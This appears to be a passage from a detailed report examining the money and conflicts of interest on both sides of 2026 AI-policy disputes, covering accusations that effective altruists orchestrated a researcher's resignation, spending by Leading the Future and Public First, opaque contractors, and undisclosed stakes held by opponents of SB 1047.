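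Scribner's account of that week describes speeches, interviews and posts, but mentions no subpoena, hearing or official investigation into the groups' donors. Senator Ted Cruz had made a formal inquiry in 2024, but he asked federal agencies about staff paid by outside sources and did not ask the funders about their grants.

### Did effective altruists stage the resignation?

On September 15, Ben Goertzel gave the fullest version of the theory that Coxon's exit was part of a plan, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He described Coxon as a long-standing "doomer" who had timed his exit with help from an organised movement. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build "artificial general intelligence" and helped popularise the term, so he has a stake in how people see the technology.

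Goertzel's documented evidence concerns Coxon's past. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, he received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits. Goertzel concedes that nobody has confirmed the exact figure.

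If Coxon had already taken a scholarship for people who wanted to improve the long-term future, then the story that he was an ordinary programmer who first became frightened by what he saw at work is wrong. But Goertzel infers the planning from Coxon's background, the good timing, and career advice from the group 80,000 Hours, which has told people to join AI companies and change them from within. Someone who followed that advice, failed to change anything and quit in frustration would look much the same from outside.

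Coxon's background adds little evidence that the movement staged his exit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gave staging a 10% chance before looking into his past. He would have ties like these 90% of the time if the movement had staged his exit, but he might still have them 60% of the time if he had acted alone, because many people who fear AI enough to quit over it have passed through the same fellowships and scholarships. Finding the ties would multiply the odds of staging by 90/60, or 1.5, and raise the chance from 10% to only about 14%.

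Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) offered better evidence on September 24. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation. One source, who had direct knowledge according to Pirate Wires, said the firm had also pre-arranged interviews for MIRI's Nate Soares that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

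If the firm was booking his interviews when he made the denial, it was misleading and he should have disclosed the arrangement. But help with publicity does not prove staging, since anyone with 173 million views and hundreds of interview requests might need it. The claim about Soares matters more because it suggests that the firm knew the date beforehand. Even if it did, the simplest explanation would be that Coxon decided to resign and told people who could help him get attention. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they knew.

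The timing also makes a plot by the movement's donors less likely. Four days before the resignation, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next big increase in safety funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings. Donors counting on Anthropic's listing would have taken a considerable risk by arranging for one of its own researchers to denounce the company before it listed.

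### Fox News and the evaluators

Reporters also wrote about the movement's funding. On September 15, in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reported for Fox News that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Moskovitz's funding of the organisation is well documented, but the claim that it pays for a coordinated campaign of "doomerism" is an accusation that Mizell attributes to critics. A donor who spends $1 billion can change which arguments people hear, but funding many groups that share a goal is not the same as directing their work.

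A more specific conflict of interest received less attention. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July breach, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reported. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, but a damaging report on OpenAI could still raise their value. This gives Redwood a reason to disclose the grant whenever it writes about OpenAI and to publish enough evidence for others to check its findings. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, so the conflict is no reason to doubt that it happened.

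Campaigners also attacked the evaluator METR, because Congress was hearing proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Foundation for Freedom Online compared such evaluators to the "counter-disinformation" specialists whom it blames for censoring social media. As evidence of METR's bias, it cited the chief executive's support for open borders and METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. Neither fact has much bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate. Federal funding was also weak evidence of loyalty to the AI safety movement, since by September 2026 the officials leading the government were attacking that movement. METR's need for access to Anthropic's models is a more serious threat to its independence.

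### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project argued that many of the people who called AI safety a paid influence operation themselves had close ties to the AI industry (Johnston, 2026). His article, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, appeared on September 25 in the newsletter Model Republic.

Johnston used AI tools and targeted keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had circulated for some time, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

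Johnston concluded that an overlapping web of accounts tied to industry, political operatives and the White House had produced or amplified much of the criticism. He described one part of this web, Innovation Council Action, as an industry-affiliated political advocacy group and linked it to the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He placed it alongside the super PAC network Leading the Future, the group Alliance for the Future, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He acknowledged that several of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties and that a few were on the left.

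His data show who posted and when, but his method can't show whether anyone coordinated the posts. He searched for hostile phrases and then studied the accounts that used them, so he had no comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the accounts attacking METR had industry ties. We would expect that by chance if half of all accounts that regularly discuss AI policy also had such ties. The spike after September 8 is also ambiguous, because a story that reached more than 100 million people would provoke its opponents whether or not they had talked to one another.

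A stronger test would include accounts that defended AI safety, and would have people check the AI tools' sorting without knowing who wrote each post. It would also look for direct signs of coordination, such as near-identical wording posted within minutes by accounts that rarely interact, or payments to the people posting. Without such evidence, Johnston makes a good case that industry-linked accounts amplified the backlash but a weak one that they organised it.

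Johnston is also a party to the dispute. OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, and his group, The Midas Project, campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He has said that Musk does not fund the group, and its income was very small in 2024, but this doesn't show who was paying for its work in 2026. People who ask critics of AI safety to reveal their backers should publish a full list of their own.

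### The Stanford Review's investigation

On October 29 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, extended the theory about Coxon to the whole summer's events. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to use the OpenAI breach, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

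Wang began by correctly noting that the open letter acknowledged organisational support from two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. He then traced the connections of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

- Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.
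- Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.
- Adler gave money in April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, most of whose funding comes from Public First, a group that Anthropic mainly funds.
- Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang counts this as a tie to effective altruism, but the institute is better known for celebrating technological progress.

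These connections show that people from the effective altruism movement helped organise the letter, which is useful for its readers to know, but not that the movement controlled the employees who signed it. Adler gave money to the committee rather than receiving it, so his donation is evidence of his politics.

Wang also points out that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Such rankings count donations from a company's employees and political committees, because American companies can't give directly to candidates. The rankings are a good reason to ask both men about their contacts with Anthropic. The speed of the bills suggests that some of the text already existed, and Obernolte's was an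 amended version of an earlier proposal. Lobbyists of all kinds keep drafts ready for when an event gets Congress's attention.

A bigger problem with the charge of premeditation is that the sequence began with a security failure at OpenAI, disclosed jointly by the company and Hugging Face, which no donor to AI safety could have scheduled. Advocates may well have planned how to use the next serious incident, and they plainly moved fast when it came. To show that they had planned this particular campaign, Wang would need messages or drafts from before July 21 that set out the letter, the bills and the resignation as parts of one effort.

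## Who pays for opposition to AI safety regulation?

Four people supplied nearly all the money behind the largest election campaign against AI regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the campaign's main super PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million. These donors have a far larger financial interest in the rules than Dan Hendrycks had in SB 1047. But committees that favour tighter rules spent more on candidates in 2026 than their opponents did, and many of their donors are anonymous.

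### Leading the Future and its donors

The super PAC Leading the Future registered on August 15, 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its supporters argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China. The group buys few advertisements itself and passes most of its money to affiliates.

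| Part of the network | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Think Big | Super PAC that backs Democrats |
| American Mission | Super PAC that backs Republicans |
| American Mission Florida | State committee that supported Byron Donalds' campaign for governor |
| Building the Future | Super PAC for data centres, which began advertising in mid-October 2026 |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) group that promotes the industry, partly through social media influencers, and need not name its donors |

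The total the network has raised is unclear. In May the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center put it at more than $125 million in its *Complaint* (2026) to the FEC. That sum includes $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and another $50 million from the two men themselves. But Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future had raised only $75.5 million by March 31, of which it had spent $24.4 million. That total is too small to include both $50 million contributions, so the complaint probably counted the same gifts twice. The watchdog's later total of more than $180 million for the whole industry may contain the same error.

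The network's own totals are also higher. It said its committees and nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, and more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The April figure is about $64 million more than the super PAC had reported. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, and some was probably only pledged. The Brockmans, for example, pledged $50 million but stopped after giving $25 million.

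*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a June message in which Brockman told colleagues he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI. The company says he acted in a personal capacity. By September, OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require AI developers to accept independent audits, and some of its employees had given more than $200,000 to an opposing super PAC. So Brockman's donations are not a reliable guide to what OpenAI wanted by then, although he still has a large stake in the company's success.

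Meta has kept its political money in its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online guide to the spending, lists $45 million in American Tech Excellence and $20 million in META California, and describes both as dormant. Two other committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, had helped to spend $1.9 million. The guide predates late July, so Meta may have spent more since. A dormant committee can still influence a state legislator who knows it has $20 million available for the next campaign.

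### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, made the comparison within days of Leading the Future's launch. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building up a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour strict rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. After Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit for his defeat.

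Fairshake also spends small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friends and makes the committee look powerful. A spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). The competitive races are much better evidence of its power. Brown also returned to the Senate, although the industry spent $64 million trying to stop him.

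The strategy helps explain why the advertisements rarely mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from both sides. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission, funded by the same donors, called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". According to the Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Gober in which the closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China".

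In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says the committees are trying not only to sway voters but partly to send a signal to other politicians. A legislator who learns that a colleague lost after writing an AI bill understands that signal, whatever the advertisements were about. To move voters, a committee does better with subjects they already care about, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites.

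Mentioning AI could also backfire. In a poll commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against industry money, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. The figure may be somewhat high because of who commissioned the poll, but even a much lower one would give campaign consultants a good reason to avoid mentioning AI.

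Disclosure therefore works badly even when the committees report their donors. A viewer in Texas who sees an advertisement about Gober's loyalty to Trump has no reason to wonder whether an AI investor paid for it. Koltai found that the committees that favour regulation also ran advertisements for a Texas Republican and a Texas Democrat, with opposite messages about Trump and no mention of AI.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

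The main network opposing Leading the Future is Public First, which launched a few months later to counter it. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group like Build American AI and funds three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run the two partisan PACs.

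In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action without mentioning any restriction on its use. Bloomberg Government reported the gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Both gifts had to go toward public education and policy work.

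Public First Action has nevertheless given its super PACs $24.3 million, according to the FEC filings in Koltai's article: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. It could have done this without using Anthropic's money. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million.

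But the restriction matters less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. A company then gives it $10 million that may pay only for education. The group can now double its election spending by putting all of its original $20 million into elections, without using any of the company's gift for them. Outsiders can't tell whether Public First Action did this, but Anthropic's gifts make it more likely that the group had money to spare for campaigns, and Anthropic surely knew that.

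The lack of information about Public First's other donors is more troubling. By its own figures, the group had received at most a quarter of its money from Anthropic by June, and about $60 million from people or organisations that the public cannot identify. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile from Molly White's newsletter, nevertheless describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. The unidentified donors may be individuals worried about AI, investors in Anthropic, or competitors of OpenAI. The group should publish their names because it campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

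The super PACs have to name their donors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First PAC on May 4, and five Anthropic employees gave a total of a little over $2.1 million in June. These gifts could be used for election spending. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Jobs and Democracy was then spending heavily on a New York primary. Money from Amodei had very probably gone to candidates, although Anthropic could accurately say that none of the company's money had.

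Anthropic says that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and should cover only developers of the most powerful models. That is true of its proposals for testing and transparency, which would cost it money. It has a more obvious interest in two other policies it supports, tighter export controls on chips and curbs on "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Both would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Either may be good policy, but someone advocating them with Anthropic's money should disclose the funding.

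Several smaller committees also supported regulation, or at least attacked the industry. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and another committee, Tomorrow Together, want to make it politically damaging to take money from the AI industry. Gage describes both as populists who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology. Most outside AI risk experts have a different worry, so it would be a mistake to treat all this money as theirs.

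### Which side spent more?

Gage's tally for November 6, which uses Transformer's tracker, attributes $44.4 million of a $72.3 million total to committees that favour regulation and $27.9 million to the industry side. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan.

The missing $6.7 million is probably mostly industry money. By the summer, Citation Needed had counted $24.7 million in spending by the Leading the Future network, and Stan relays a WIRED estimate that the network spent about $10 million more in the general election. The total is nearly $35 million, well above the $27.9 million in Gage's tally. The two methods also differ within single races. For the South Carolina Senate race, Gage gives $3.2 million from FEC records but $4.8 million from press reports. Even if the entire $6.7 million is industry money, committees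 that favour regulation still spent more, by $44.4 million to $34.6 million.

Larger totals include the cryptocurrency industry's spending or count money raised rather than spent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million in cryptocurrency industry spending. In June, *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight, 2026) listed more than $237 million raised by 17 committees, but only $54 million spent.

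These counts leave out most of what the nonprofits do, so they don't show which side spent more on persuading the public. If Public First Action raised $80 million by June and another $20 million from Anthropic in July, more than $75 million of that money did not go to its super PACs. Leading the Future has a similar amount, $64 million, that is unexplained. The November totals also predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on December 3. Those reports will cover the last weeks of the campaign but will not identify the nonprofits' donors.

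### The $27 million fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He was an ideal target for Leading the Future because defeating him would show other state legislators what could happen to them if they wrote an AI bill.

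| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| Other committees favouring regulation | For Bores | About $6 million |
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Press reports give different totals for the race because they count different committees, as the table shows. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million includes the smaller committees that supported Bores. Stan puts Public First's share a little higher, at about $15 million.

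Bores lost to Lasher, another assemblyman, who had been the favourite and won with 39% of the vote. The two sides had nearly equal funding. Bores had $19 million of support, while outside money against him or for Lasher came to about $18 million, including $8 million of attacks and Bloomberg's gift. The attacks may have cost Bores some votes, but nobody has shown that they changed the result.

Leading the Future didn't gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Bores later said that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. The network may still have achieved its larger aim if state legislators now hesitate to write AI bills. A researcher could test this by comparing how many AI bills state legislators introduced before and after the primary, especially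 legislators who hope to run for Congress. At least one candidate, Doug Fiefia, drew the opposite lesson. Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported.

### The general election

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

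Among competitive races, the network spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two House Republicans whom the network had supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, although White found that the network's money for Buckhout went to her primary. The winning candidates supported by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a House seat in California.

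The main results follow a clear pattern by party. The table covers the races Gage names individually and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the industry backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Republican Scott Singer. Public First had spent about $857,000 supporting Singer. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did.

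The same problem affects the most impressive record of the election. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together say that all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they targeted ten different people, and nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so his defeat is slightly better evidence that the attacks worked.

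Voters rejected the industry more directly on data centres, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes are much better evidence of public opinion about AI's physical expansion than the candidate races are, but they are little evidence of what voters think about extinction risk or safety testing. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, and Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

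### Two Delaware companies

Leading the Future's filings name its donors but show very little about who received the money. American Mission paid almost everything it spent to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid almost everything to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. By late October 2026, Summit Ridge had received $17.4 million and Lantern had received $21.3 million, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

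Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about the arrangement on May 5, when the total was just over $10.5 million. It found that both companies used private mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, had no websites, and apparently worked for nobody outside the network. Their reported services included polling, television advertising, text messages and bank fees. A single new firm would rarely provide all of these, so the group argued that the companies were passing the money on to other businesses.

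Whether this breaks the law depends on how independent the companies are. A political committee must report everyone it pays more than $200 a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, it does not have to list a contractor's own suppliers if the contractor is separate from the committee, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail these tests, and cites three past cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that had hidden the real recipients of their money.

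The complaint is strong on the last test, because neither company seems to have looked for other customers. It is weaker on the first two, because the watchdog has not identified who owns or runs the companies. The law is also less settled than the three cases suggest. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name the final recipient only when the contractor was a mere conduit. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal.

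If the watchdog is right, the network hid its contractors, which is less serious than hiding its donors but still matters. Super PACs are barred from coordinating with candidates, and one way to detect coordination is to check whether both use the same consultants. Voters also can't tell whether any of the money for "research" or "consulting" went to people who comment publicly on AI policy. There is no evidence that it did, but such a payment would be the kind of conflict that critics of AI risk experts have demanded to know about. The FEC could investigate, but by late October it had too few commissioners to act on the complaint.

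## Were industry-funded critics examined as closely?

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint about Leading the Future's contractors in May 2026, two and a half years after Politico first wrote about Horizon's fellows. In between, reporters and watchdogs also looked at company-funded fellows, the investments of people who fought SB 1047, and professors with technology company grants. Some of what they found was more awkward than anything written about safety groups.

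A fair comparison should cover the same four points for both sides: what they had to disclose, what the press reported, whether officials looked into it, and whether anyone gave up an interest. The press treated the two sides more evenly than people in either camp usually admit. The biggest difference came afterwards. Dan Hendrycks gave up his shares in a small start-up within a week of an article about them. Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill he supported, kept running a company reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and Governor Newsom chose her to advise him on AI.

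### Fellows paid by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Politico investigated company-funded fellows in December 2023, less than two months after its Horizon article. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* summarises the investigation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had set up a rapid response team for AI that October and sent six researchers to Senate offices, including Chuck Schumer's, until August 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funding. Google and OpenAI had never funded an AAAS technology programme before.

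The two fellowships began in similar ways. Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's, while the AAAS team grew out of a suggestion by Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He proposed it to AAAS's chief executive over dinner in July 2023, and AAAS decided to go ahead within weeks. Mundie said that he acted on his own and never discussed the plan with any company he worked for. He did tell "friends", who he said decided for themselves whether to fund it. AAAS said that the companies could not influence whom it hired or where the fellows went, and Horizon said almost exactly the same about its donors.

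Both groups are public charities, so neither had to name its donors publicly. AAAS told Politico what share the companies paid, but Horizon's director did not answer the same question. The shares were close. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied at least 39% of the grants Horizon recorded from 2022 to 2024.

Horizon depends more on one donor. The AAAS programme would have lost about 7% of its money, on average, if a single company had pulled out. But the AAAS fellows had the more direct conflict of interest. They advised senators on subjects such as intellectual property, where Congress's decisions can make or lose money for companies that train models on other people's work. Horizon's main donor also has a commercial tie, through Moskovitz's link to Anthropic, but it is weaker.

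Tim Stretton, the watchdog who had objected to Horizon's fellows, also objected to the AAAS team, saying it was "never a good situation for companies to basically fund congressional staff." His earlier description of fellows as staffers the AI industry had inserted into Congress fits the AAAS team much better than Horizon.

The Horizon story lasted longer. Senator Cruz cited Moskovitz's fellows in his 2024 inquiry, and the Washington Examiner covered Horizon again in 2025. Cruz's inquiry formally covered outside-paid staff regardless of funder, but he sent it to executive agencies, which had no reason to hold records on Senate fellows. Horizon probably drew some of the extra attention because it grew far larger than the six-person AAAS team. AAAS, the companies and Congress all defended the arrangement, and Horizon kept its main donor.

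Companies have other ways to reach congressional staff. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen aides to Austin. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. A trip is much shorter than a fellowship, but Shaw describes these aides as drafting a federal bill, while Horizon's critics had to guess whether its fellows drafted anything.

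Ordinary lobbying costs far more than fellowships or trips. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts 2025 spending at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together. The total of $48.5 million is nearly five times Horizon's average yearly grants, though some of it paid for lobbying on subjects other than AI. Companies must report this spending by law, and everyone knows whom a Meta lobbyist works for, so investigative reporters probably find lobbying less interesting than a little-known foundation, even if lobbying has more effect on the law.

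### What SB 1047's opponents owned

An opponent of SB 1047 had a business interest closely resembling Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, published in Fortune on August 6, 2024, three weeks after Gray Swan's launch, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt academics, open-source developers and small companies. Li is a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a database that researchers use to train and test image recognition. She had also co-founded World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models of the three-dimensional world and had funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Neither her article nor the author line under its headline mentions World Labs.

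World Labs was less of a secret than Gray Swan had been when Hendrycks testified. The press had reported its existence in May, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*, but the company launched publicly only in September. Verdict names Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz as one of the investors who led its $230 million funding round. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation* (Brice, 2024) describes him as a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047. Li's article therefore helped a campaign led by one of her investors.

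Other opponents were more open about their interests. TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, ends with a note listing his positions at the investment firm AI Fund and the company LandingAI. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Senator Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade body, openly opposed the bill on investors' behalf.

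| Person or group | View of the bill | Interest | Disclosed while arguing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan Hendrycks | For | Co-founder of Gray Swan | Not publicly when he testified |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Co-founder of World Labs | Not in her Fortune article |
| Andrew Ng | Against | AI Fund, LandingAI and others | Yes, in his author note |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Chief AI scientist at Meta | His job was well known |
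| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Stakes in nearly 100 AI developers | Yes, in its letter to Wiener |
| NVCA | Against | Represents venture investors | Yes |

Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, thought Andreessen Horowitz's disclosures still fell short. He wrote that the firm presented itself as a defender of "little tech" without mentioning its investments in OpenAI and Facebook. LeCun made a similar appeal on behalf of small companies, writing that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." But Meta, his employer, had its own reasons to dislike the law. It released its largest models for anyone to download and modify, and the law might make it liable for what other people did with them.

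Li's financial interest in defeating the bill was probably small, like Hendrycks's interest in passing it. The bill covered a new model only if it cost more than $100 million to train, and $100 million was 43% of the money World Labs had raised. The investors had a much larger interest because they owned stakes in many companies, some of which would certainly have had to comply.

The press treated the two founders differently. Pirate Wires published a whole article about Hendrycks's stake three days after Gray Swan launched. Lovely gave Li's stake one sentence, nine days after her op-ed, noting that Fortune's readers had not been told about the investment. When Fortune (2024) covered the dispute that July, it introduced LeCun as Meta's chief scientist, which let readers see his interest, but it introduced Ng as a former founder of Google Brain and Li as a Stanford professor, which did not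 reveal theirs.

This mattered because politicians relied on Li as an independent academic. *Lies and deception* (2024), by Lovely and another journalist, reports that Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li approvingly when publicly opposing the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

Li's stake was public by the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Fortune (2024) mentioned World Labs when it reported that he had chosen her to lead a group of researchers who would propose new rules. The choice looks odd compared with the treatment of Hendrycks, but the group did not simply protect AI investors. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law California passed in 2025, SB 53, carried out the group's recommendations that the largest developers publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents. Wiener wrote both bills and had a reason to claim the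 experts' support, but a group that put investors first would probably not have made recommendations he could cite.

Li did not leave her company. Fortune's later profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, lists her as World Labs' chief executive, on leave from her Stanford professorship. Divesting would have been a lot to ask, since she would have given up far more than Hendrycks, who had only an advisory role at Gray Swan, but she could easily have disclosed the company in her article.

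### Could founders have gone to jail?

Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the most alarming argument against SB 1047, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The claim had some basis in the bill's text, which until the August 2024 amendments required developers to certify certain facts about a model's risks under penalty of perjury. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that perjury can carry up to four years in prison in California.

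Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains why the conclusion was wrong. To convict someone of perjury, a California prosecutor must prove that the person wilfully stated something they knew was false. A founder who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not be guilty of perjury. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, and juries convict even less often. But Brookings took seriously a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

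Andreessen Horowitz defended a more careful version of the claim. In its letter to Wiener, the firm accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. But it argued that company officers would have to swear to vague matters such as the size of the harms a model might cause, and could face charges for leaving out some remote disaster. This is a reasonable argument that the provision would frighten people and raise their legal costs, but a weak argument that it would send them to prison, since vague wording would make it harder to prove that a founder knew a judgement about risk was false. The legislature replaced the perjury provision with ordinary civil liability, and Ng listed this among the changes that had made the bill "less bad".

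Brookings also examined three other claims.

- **Proof of safety.** Critics said that developers would have to guarantee that a model could never cause a catastrophe. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."
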